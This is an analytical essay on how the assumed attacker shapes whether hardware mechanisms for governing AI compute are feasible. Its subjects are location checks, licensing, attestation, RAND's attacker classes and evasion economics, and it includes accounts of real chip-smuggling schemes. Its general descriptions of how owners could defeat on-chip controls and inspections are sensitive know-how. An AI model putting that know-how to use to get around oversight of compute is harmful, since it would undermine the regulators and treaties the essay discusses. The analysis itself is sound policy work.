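# How the assumed attacker decides whether an AI governance mechanism is feasible

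## Why the same mechanism can be feasible and infeasible

AI governance is the effort by governments, companies and international bodies to set and enforce rules for how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many of the rules under discussion depend on hardware. Some would require the chips behind large AI systems to report their location, stop working without a current permit, or supply proof of what their owners used them for. Ansari (2026) complains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such proposals rarely settle whether engineers can build these mechanisms, "at what cost, on what timeline, and against what threat model". A threat model specifies what needs protecting and from whom, what access and resources the attacker has, and what the designer does not consider.

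The tachograph is an older example of the same problem. With a few exceptions, trucks in Europe must carry this instrument, which records the vehicle's speed and the driver's working hours. The driver has a reason to falsify the record and sits next to the instrument all day. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who advised the British government on tachographs, describes the case in *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of the third edition of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020).

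A driver who loses track of the time has little defence, because the record shows the hours and an inspector can read it at the roadside. A haulage firm that plans around the instrument does much better. In a survey of 1,060 convictions from before the switch to digital tachographs, about 70% involved no tampering at all. The standard trick needed two drivers, who set out from opposite ends of a 500-mile route, swapped trucks halfway, put in fresh charts and drove home. Each then carried paperwork suggesting that he had spent every other night on the road. Another 20% or so of the offenders interfered with the cables or power supply, some 6% with the instrument, and under 1% used a purpose-built electronic device. (Those devices were very hard to find, so the true share was probably higher.)

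European regulators responded with digital tachographs, which encrypt the signal from the gearbox sensor. Sellers of cheating equipment then produced a box that simulates a gearbox. The driver puts the real sensor inside it, and the tachograph receives false readings that are correctly encrypted. A change in the law visibly helped in Britain. In March 2018 officials gained the power to fine drivers on the spot for past offences in their records, and the number of fines rose almost tenfold.

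So the tachograph works against a forgetful driver, but it works against a firm with two drivers and a meeting point only if inspectors compare the tachograph's records with fuel receipts, delivery papers and road camera footage.

### Chips and weights as points of control

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic that neural networks need, in huge quantities and in parallel. Much of the literature uses Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip with 80 billion transistors, as its example. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), frontier companies typically train on very large numbers of accelerators, for example more than 100,000 H100s, and spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

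That concentration is a large part of why governments took an interest. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. A few companies dominate the supply, including Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in chipmaking equipment. According to a figure O'Gara and colleagues cite, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them need not affect much else.

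A regulator can also count computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). But the developer reports how many operations the training took. Ansari found that none of the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check that figure.

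Model weights are the other point of control. They are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model behaves. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and after a release or a theft nobody can recall the copies.

Controlling the buildings that hold chips would be the simplest way to govern them, but this often fails because, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), economic pressure and strategic interest put powerful chips in places with limited oversight. Most of the mechanisms below are meant to keep some control over chips after they reach such places.

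- Export controls are laws under which a state forbids or licenses the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to certain countries and buyers.
- A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply sets a maximum distance. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, this could confirm that a chip is not in China.
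- Offline licensing makes a chip depend on a permit that runs out. A regulator issues a cryptographic licence good for a set amount of computation, and once the chip has done that much work it slows down or stops until the owner obtains another.
- Limits on cluster size cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, because the usual methods of training a frontier model need fast links between chips.
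- Attestation gives a distant party a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it runs.
- Weight security covers whatever keeps the file of weights from leaving its owner's control, from guards and access rules to encryption. Under the proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), chips could encrypt weights before the file leaves the device, possibly so that only particular other devices could decrypt it.
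- Verification of an agreement means checking that a state or company which promised to limit its AI work has done so. The checkers want to know that the declared data centres do only what their owner declared, and that there are no undeclared ones. They can draw on inspections, electricity use and reports from the chips.

### The security features underneath

The mechanisms that run on a chip lean on a small set of features that engineers developed for other purposes.

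Firmware is the low-level software that operates hardware. Signed firmware carries a digital signature, which the manufacturer computes with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it since. The chip runs this check at startup and refuses firmware that fails.

The check has to rely on something that an owner cannot simply overwrite. Engineers call this the root of trust. It is the part of the chip that the other security checks depend on, and its keys are set at manufacture. Nvidia fuses these keys into the H100.

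Attestation gives the same assurance to someone far away. The chip signs a report on its identity and software with its own private key, which should never leave the chip. A regulator with the chip's public key can then check whether the report is genuine. O'Gara and colleagues sketch a scheme that would also cover usage, in which the chip would meter clock cycles or a similar measure of activity and sign the readings.

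A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. A company can use one to run a confidential model on rented hardware. In governance, an auditor might use one to test a model without seeing its weights.

A signature shows which chip produced a report and that nobody changed the report on the way, but not that the meter behind it measured correctly. The private key also has to stay private, since anyone who extracts it can sign false reports that pass the check.

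### The owner as attacker

Ordinary computer security mostly protects the owner, so the owner and the security engineer have the same goal. A bank wants thieves kept out of its computers, so it locks the doors, installs the updates and reports the break-ins. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives the example of Google, which uses on-chip features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres.

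In hardware governance, the adversary is often the device's owner and, as Ansari stresses, has physical possession of it. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including a company that wants to evade a regulation. Such an owner pays for the electricity, controls the network connection and decides who enters the building, so a locked door, which would protect a bank, here helps the attacker. The owner can also practise on spare chips, and if an attempt destroys one, nobody outside has to know.

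It is unusual, but not new, for a device to monitor or restrict the person who has it. When James Watt licensed his steam-engine patents, each engine carried a sealed counter of its revolutions, which his inspectors read to bill the customer. Many video games rely on a security chip in the player's own computer to prevent cheating. The stakes are higher with AI accelerators, because an owner who defeats the controls on a hundred thousand of them might be able to train a frontier model, while a player who defeats an anti-cheat system only wins some games.

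Chip companies built today's security features for commercial use. CNAS warned that these features are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues add that using the same components for governance would make them a much more attractive target and increase the damage from a successful attack. A good security record in commercial clouds is therefore weak evidence that a chip would withstand attack by an owner with a laboratory and a motive.

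Weight security is a partial exception because an AI company owns its weights and wants to protect them. The thief is an outsider, who may recruit someone inside the company. The operator of the machines becomes a potential attacker only when the weights are on machines that someone else runs.

### Three kinds of attacker

Anderson, in *Monitoring Systems*, a chapter from an earlier edition of his textbook, tells designers to consider the attacker's "skill, equipment and determination". Security researchers have formal rankings of attackers, but three rough types are enough to show how much a mechanism's feasibility depends on the attacker.

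A careless owner breaks rules through neglect. It lets a licence lapse, moves servers abroad without telling anyone, or puts off a firmware update for a year. It never tries to defeat the mechanism, so the mechanism only has to work when nobody interferes with it. Many owners may be like this. Anderson helped design a standard for prepayment electricity meters that reached 68 million meters in 98 countries, and he judges in *Monitoring and Metering* that most people won't cheat unless someone makes cheating seem easy and safe.

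A motivated company gains from evasion, has money and skilled staff, and fears getting caught. In the electricity business, crooked firms bought meters and a vending station on the open market, installed them in housing estates and told the tenants to buy their tokens from them. They didn't need to break any cryptography. Such a company compares the cost of evasion, including the risk of prosecution or of losing its chip supply, with the cost of obeying. Imperfect protection can therefore be enough to deter it. Ansari asks only that circumvention cost a commercial attacker more than compliance.

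A nation-state attacker has intelligence services, specialised laboratories and, often, the hardware itself, in buildings that no foreign inspector enters without permission. Fines do not worry it. It may still have reasons to be careful. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the case that a state inside an agreement wants any cheating to stay hidden, and takes a condition for deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

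p × C > G

Here p is the probability of detection, C is the loss the state would suffer if caught, and G is what it expects to gain by cheating. If C is ten times G, any chance of detection above one in ten is enough to deter cheating. This is much easier to achieve than making cheating physically impossible. But it relies on C being large, and C may be almost zero for a state that has openly left the agreement or never joined. The same mechanism, on an unchanged chip, could be adequate against a government one year and nearly worthless against it the next.

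### What a verdict has to include

The word "feasible" also covers both whether engineers can build a mechanism and whether it will withstand attack. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and gives remote attestation two ratings. It is near-term if designers build on existing commercial hardware, but it still requires research and development if it has to resist a nation-state with physical access. Quoting only one of these ratings would be accurate but would mislead the reader.

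Feasibility also depends on how long chips stay in use. O'Gara and colleagues assume around three years for accelerators. Longer use gives attackers more time to study a design, and the microscopes and ion-beam tools that help them are getting cheaper. A defence that lasts three years may be good enough if the next generation of chips fixes the weaknesses that attackers found, but probably not if owners keep the old chips running for ten years.

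Feasibility also depends on whether anyone can physically inspect the chips. CNAS suggests that where occasional inspections are possible, it could be enough to make chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves lasting traces. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies more on people. Its design requires guards, access controls and inspectors who confirm the wiring and installation, but they don't have to examine the silicon in depth. Neither approach is much use when a chip has been smuggled into an unknown building.

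Engineers cannot settle alone how much certainty is enough. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a political choice, and a government that could tolerate a small amount of undetected cheating will accept mechanisms that a more fearful government rejects. Engineers can state the conditions under which a mechanism works, so a claim that it is feasible should specify against whom, for how long, and with what inspections.

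## How attackers are described and ranked

CNAS's phrase "a well-resourced attacker with physical access" covers only the attacker's money and access. To build a defence, an engineer would also need to know the attacker's goal, skill and available time, how many devices it must defeat, and how much it minds getting caught.

The goal matters most, because it largely settles the number of devices. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an attacker who wants to steal data may need to break into only one device, while an attacker who wants to escape a licensing rule may have to modify thousands or millions. (Their proposal, flexHEG for short, would add to each AI accelerator a processor that checks how the owner uses it, inside an enclosure that protects against tampering.)

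Access can mean a network connection or physical possession of a chip. A state that takes part in manufacturing can have access before the chip is finished. Skill and money overlap, but a rich attacker can't always hire the right people, especially when the work is illegal and any of them might report it. The time available depends partly on how soon owners replace their chips. Inspections and fines won't deter an attacker that doesn't mind getting caught.

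### Rankings from security engineering

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. For an AI chip, Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that the owner knows the whole design of the governance feature and lacks only the keys. Petrie and Aarne accept this and want flexHEG to be open source, partly so that rival states can check it for back doors.

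The best-known ranking of attackers comes from IBM. In 1991 Abraham, Dolan, Double and Stevens described the company's Transaction Security System, a family of cryptographic products, and sorted its potential attackers into three classes.

- Class I attackers are clever outsiders. They are often very intelligent, but they know too little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They usually exploit an existing weakness instead of creating one.
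- Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders, with specialised training, good instruments and potential access to most of the system.
- Class III attackers are funded organisations. They can assemble teams of specialists, buy the most advanced tools and recruit Class II attackers to help.

These classes cover skill, money and access but leave out the number of devices and the fear of detection. The names also fit AI chips poorly, because the owner of an accelerator is an outsider to the company that designed it but has the device entirely to itself.

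The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, has a finer scale. Evaluators estimate the "attack potential" that a particular attack requires by adding up points for five factors. Version 3.1 of the evaluation method uses these ranges:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
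| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Critical, known to very few people: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | At least a month's access or 100 samples: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker with basic potential could succeed. The next bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19) and high (20 to 24), and a total of 25 or more is beyond high.

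The same attack on the same chip can be rated differently depending on the attacker's access. For example, a hypothetical attack on a chip's licence check takes one expert up to two months (7 points for time, 6 for expertise), relies on public documents (0) and needs specialised laboratory equipment (4). If the attacker owns the chip, access is unlimited (0) and the total is 17, or moderate. If the attacker is an outsider and the chip is in somebody else's data centre, the attack requires more than a month of access to a guarded machine. This adds 10 points, and the total of 27 is rated beyond high.

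Giving points for the secret design knowledge an attack requires is in tension with Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Secrecy does slow attackers down, so it is reasonable to give some points for it, but a single leak would remove those points from every chip of that design at once.

The window of opportunity includes the number of samples an attacker uses up during the attack, but not the number of chips the attacker ultimately needs to free. Smart-card evaluators have a variant that comes closer to measuring this, with separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it. That distinction matters for AI chips because an owner might need to repeat the attack a hundred thousand times.

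### Covert and overt attackers

None of these scales properly accounts for an attacker's fear of getting caught. Cryptographers had mostly studied two kinds of dishonest party. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages than it should. A malicious party will do anything, and protocols that withstand it tend to be slow. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell argued that companies and governments often fall between the two, because they would cheat if they could get away with it but fear the consequences of being caught.

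Aumann and Lindell called such a party a covert adversary. It may break any rule. The protocol only has to ensure that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with at least some fixed probability, which they called the deterrence factor. If the deterrence factor is one half, the honest parties have at least an even chance of detecting each attempt.

An overt attacker breaks the rules openly and no longer cares about being detected. A covert attacker can become overt overnight, with the same staff and laboratories.

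### RAND's five classes

Several authors have since ranked attackers for AI. The most detailed ranking is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND on how AI companies can prevent the theft of their models. Its five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, describe the staff, time and money behind an attack. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to the theft of training techniques and know-how.

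| Class | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
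| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each class describes an operation, not the organisation running it. A state capable of OC5 operations will also run many cheaper ones, and according to the definitions the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. RAND's estimates of what each class can do are for a single operation. If one OC4 operation has a small chance of success, a state that tries repeatedly has a much better chance.

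RAND acknowledges that its scale combines several different qualities. This is awkward at OC3, which includes both well-equipped crime groups with no existing access and disgruntled employees who have access but little equipment. RAND grouped them because a company would have to invest about as much to stop either, although the measures differ.

The scale is also least certain at the top. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed much more about what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they know of never become public.

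Attackers in a low class can still succeed. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several methods feasible even for OC1 attackers, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes. RAND pairs each class with a security level of the same number, from SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attackers in that class.

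### Rankings by setting

The CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* ranks three contexts in which chips might operate: "minimally, covertly, and openly adversarial". The defences a chip needs depend on the context, so CNAS recommends flexible export licences, under which the US Commerce Department would use a chip's security features to decide where a company may send it. Early versions of these features, delivered as firmware updates, could add a precaution to exports that the government had already planned to allow. Chips for more hostile places would have to wait for stronger hardware and for tests by hired attackers.

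This usefully connects the threat model to a decision that officials make. However, a country is only a rough guide to the type of attacker, since the same city may contain a military laboratory and a university that merely fails to file its paperwork.

Petrie and Aarne describe four scenarios, based on what the mechanism is for.

In domestic oversight, a government checks AI developers under its own laws, and Petrie and Aarne treat the developers as covert adversaries. A developer may have the chips in its own building, but it can tell only a few trusted employees about any tampering because each of them might become a whistleblower. If inspectors pick chips at random, the company has to make its tampering hard to detect or confine it to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. It may prefer a method that it can explain away, such as exploiting a firmware flaw or an ambiguity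 in the rules. Still, companies sometimes manage larger conspiracies. At Volkswagen, dozens of employees helped make the technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

In treaty verification, the suspected cheat is a state. Petrie and Aarne again assume a covert adversary, since a state that broke the treaty openly would leave nothing to verify. But this adversary could assign hundreds of specialists, whose job includes keeping secrets, to defeat the mechanism. The state may also have helped to design or manufacture the mechanism, giving it a chance to plant a subtle weakness. Petrie and Aarne think it may be very difficult to rule out such weaknesses with confidence.

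Treaty enforcement is harder still, because the mechanism has to keep working after the state that owns the chips has decided to break the treaty. The state might cheat covertly at first and overtly later. Once it is overt, it could have thousands of experts look for flaws exploitable across its whole fleet, or set up a routine process for disabling the mechanism chip by chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose tamper evidence for covert attackers and, for overt ones, a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can get around the rules.

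The fourth scenario is defending AI systems against outsiders or rogue employees who want to steal the weights or other secrets. These attackers might need to compromise only one device.

### Ansari's three tiers

Ansari ranks attackers by what they can realistically do to a chip in their possession. Tier 1 consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules. They mostly look for logical weaknesses, such as poorly protected firmware or a mistake in how a chip checks its licence. Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle deal with these attacks.

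Tier 2 covers well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions. They can also use commercially available equipment for some physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to work out its secrets, but only on selected chips. Tier 3 covers nation-states with laboratories that specialise in finding faults in semiconductors. These states can alter a chip's circuits or reverse-engineer its entire design.

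According to Ansari, even a nation-state could not plausibly afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious threat from states is a back door added during design or manufacture, which would spread through a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne are less willing to dismiss physical attacks at scale. They think the feasibility of such attacks depends on how often a modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and the time and cost per chip.

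Ansari is probably right about microscopic circuit editing. But a laboratory might need to study only a few chips to find a flaw that technicians could then exploit on the rest with ordinary tools, or that software could exploit alone. A state's ability to attack at scale depends on whether such a flaw exists, which can't be inferred from the state's tier.

### Where the rankings line up

The table shows where the careless owner, the motivated company and the nation-state attacker fall in each ranking. Some of these placements are judgements, particularly for CNAS, whose contexts describe settings, not attackers. The table omits the Common Criteria because they score attacks rather than attackers.

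| Ranking | Careless owner | Motivated company | Nation-state attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | No class | Class II or III | Class III |
| Aumann and Lindell | Neither covert nor overt | Covert | Covert inside an agreement, overt after leaving it |
| RAND | No class | OC3, or OC4 by budget alone | OC4 or OC5 |
| CNAS | Minimally adversarial | Covertly adversarial | Covertly or openly adversarial |
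| Petrie and Aarne | No scenario | Domestic oversight | Treaty verification or treaty enforcement |
| Ansari | No tier | Tier 1, or Tier 2 in a permissive jurisdiction | Tier 3 |

Almost none of the scales in the table include the careless owner, because security engineers rank people who attack things. A mechanism can therefore look hopeless when judged by nearly every scale and still work well for careless owners. For these owners, the main concern is reliability, such as how often the mechanism raises a false alarm or fails after a missed update.

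A company motivated to evade a governance mechanism is hard to rank. IBM's scheme would put a large AI developer in the top class because it has money and can assemble a team. Ansari puts the same firm in the bottom tier, reasoning that its realistic attacks are mostly logical. Both placements are reasonable, but anyone who reads "lowest tier" as "little skill" will underestimate the company. RAND's scale doesn't help much either. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could afford $10 million for evasion, an OC4 budget, but it would lack a state operation's legal cover and power to intercept communications.

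The most serious mismatch is that a chip's owner already has access to it, while RAND designed its classes for theft. The outside attackers in OC1 to OC3 start with no access to the organisation and spend much of their effort getting in. An owner with an OC2 attacker's budget may therefore be able to do things to a chip that a much richer thief could not, and a data centre protected to SL3 would not necessarily stop an OC3-sized company that owned the building.

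RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign government that steals weights in secret. It warns that companies will find security much harder if their own government is willing to use its domestic powers against them. A government that holds the chips on its own territory has a similar advantage.

Some attackers don't fit neatly into any column. A company that evades another country's export controls with its own government's approval wants profit, but it has little to fear from the local police and might be able to borrow a state laboratory. Ansari's Tier 2 is the closest match, though the state laboratory belongs in Tier 3. Petrie and Aarne's fourth scenario fits no column because its attacker is a thief who does not own the chips.

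### When protection is secure enough

Petrie and Aarne want circumvention to cost more than it brings in "for most actors in most circumstances". They put this in words only, but it is easy to write as an inequality. For an attacker who cares about expected gains and losses, evasion pays when

V·N > F + c·N + p·L

V is the value to the attacker of freeing one chip from the control, and N is the number of chips the attacker frees. F is the one-time cost of developing the attack, and c is the cost of applying it to each chip. The chance of detection is p, and L is the attacker's loss if caught. The deterrence condition p × C > G is the same comparison, where C is L and G is the attacker's gain after the costs of the attack.

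If V is greater than c, the inequality can be rearranged to show how many chips the attacker must free before evasion pays:

N > (F + p·L) / (V − c)

If c is greater than V, evasion is never worthwhile, however many chips the attacker has. The cost per chip matters so much against large owners because they can spread a fixed cost that would deter someone with fifty chips over a hundred thousand. The worst case for the defender is a break-once attack, whose result the attacker can reuse on many devices at little further cost. Then c is close to zero, and only the fixed cost F and the risk of detection deter the attacker.

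The chance of detection usually rises with the number of chips. Suppose that inspectors examine k chips at random from a large fleet and always recognise tampering when they see it. If the owner has tampered with a share q of the fleet, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If 100 chips are inspected, an owner who has altered 1% of the fleet has a 63% chance of being caught, while one who has altered 0.1% has about a 10% chance. A covert attacker therefore has a good reason to keep N small, and a rule that can only be usefully broken with thousands of chips is easier to protect than a secret that can leak from a single chip. V·N describes the gain from stealing weights poorly, because the first successful break-in yields the entire gain.

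For an overt attacker the term p·L drops out. It may seem odd that it disappears just when detection becomes certain. The reason is that L covers only the loss that discovery would add. A state that openly leaves a treaty may face sanctions or worse, but it has accepted those consequences by leaving, and it will suffer them whether or not it then opens up its chips. Finding the tampering adds nothing to the punishment. What remains is

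V·N > F + c·N

Seals and inspections work mainly by raising p, so they no longer affect the decision, and the hardware alone has to make the attack expensive. A tamper response raises c because each failed attempt destroys an accelerator. If half of all attempts fail this way, the attacker loses an average of one accelerator for every one it frees.

These terms are easier to estimate for companies than for states. For a company, V is roughly the extra profit from a chip that ignores the rules. A state that believes its security depends on having the best AI may value the same chip far more, and no market price will show how much. F is also easy to get wrong. RAND notes that analysts often judge an attack by the price of developing it, such as $500,000 for a way to break into the Chrome browser. But a state that has already paid for tools and staff can reuse them, so it pays much less than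 the full price for each further attack.

Petrie and Aarne's own historical example shows how far off such estimates can be. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system of its own, but they cite it as an agreement that verified compliance imperfectly and still made secret violations riskier through impromptu inspections. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining the convention. Its leaders evidently thought V·N was large and p·L was small.

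## Smuggled and rented chips

US export controls on AI chips offer evidence of how real evaders behave. So far they have acted more like the haulage firms that swapped trucks halfway than like a state with a laboratory. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies still wanted the chips and could afford them. Some bought from smugglers, while others rented chips in data centres outside China, which for years appeared to be legal.

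### From the factory to the buyer

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send such servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, which alleges the following steps:

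1. The co-founder and the manager worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name.
2. The defendants and Company-1 prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that the manufacturer would approve the sale.
3. The manufacturer shipped the servers to Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
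4. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes.
5. The boxes went to China without an export licence.

Until the fourth step, each shipment looked like an ordinary sale to a permitted country.

The defendants also allegedly prepared for inspections by staging thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines already in China. Some were in a rented warehouse when the manufacturer's auditors came in August 2025. The broker and another man allegedly reused the dummies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers.

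Other smugglers have allegedly used simpler versions of this scheme. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Texas. According to one complaint, straw buyers (people posing as the real customer) obtained Nvidia chips and sent them to warehouses in the United States, where workers replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented company, SANDKYAN, and the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that most of the Chinese sellers journalists interviewed used overseas shell companies and simple tricks, such as labelling shipments as tea or toys.

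### Charges and convictions

Courts have tested only a small part of this. In the Super Micro case, the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the manager has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

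The $2.5 billion often cited in news reports about the case is what Company-1 spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of those servers went to China, but they give a figure only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted.

Operation Gatekeeper led to an earlier conviction. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, with more than $50 million in funding from China. When the Justice Department announced the operation that December, two other men faced charges but had not been convicted.

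In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported charges against four people who allegedly used a sham real-estate company to send 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which held newer chips. Another three people face charges over an alleged route through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations as of November 2026.

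The joint statement mainly concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and in June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement announces no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

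The suspicion rests largely on chips that are unaccounted for. Press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) say that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, but they could also be in storage or in a building that nobody counted. The type of attacker is also unclear. US officials disagree about evidence of a link to Chinese intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. If the link exists, a state may have been using a company's methods.

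### How many chips

In 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands, and thought independent entrepreneurs were behind most of the smuggling. Its 2025 paper estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

CNAS extrapolated this figure from known cases and modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large batches directly from server builders or chip makers, and re-export some of them. CNAS repeatedly drew values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, to see how widely the totals varied. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity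 China acquired in 2024.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a newer estimate in April 2026. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents because some chips, such as Nvidia's B200, are more powerful than an H100. Its median for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch got this figure by blending two estimates. For the first, it added up publicly alleged diversions, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total for false or exaggerated claims and raised it for unnoticed cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely volume per seller and allowed for chips that bypass these sellers, which gave about 700,000.

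The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because some cases appear in both and Epoch took much of its seller data from CNAS. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. The result also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch puts this share between 10% and 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the total is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%.

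Nvidia considers known diversion negligible, which is fair relative to its worldwide business. Epoch's figures imply that the alleged diversions amount to a little over 1% of the world's AI computing power. But they also equal roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which matters more for a policy meant to limit China's supply. Nvidia also says that it cannot see where hardware goes after it leaves authorised channels (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). If so, the diversions it knows about are a poor guide to the total.

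### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them, sending its data and instructions over the network and downloading the trained model. Epoch's estimate excludes such rentals, and their scale is uncertain. But MeriTalk describes a senator's letter citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

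The rules seemed to allow Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. A Commerce Department rule of October 2023 barred exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly address whether this covered chips whose computing time a Chinese company rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) remarks that companies had little reason to smuggle chips into China when they could apparently rent them legally in a nearby country.

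Commerce had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would change the underlying statute. Commerce had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm still described the act as "proposed" in mid-November 2026.

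By then Commerce had decided not to wait. On 16 November it released an interim rule on remote access, to take effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of computing power. That threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

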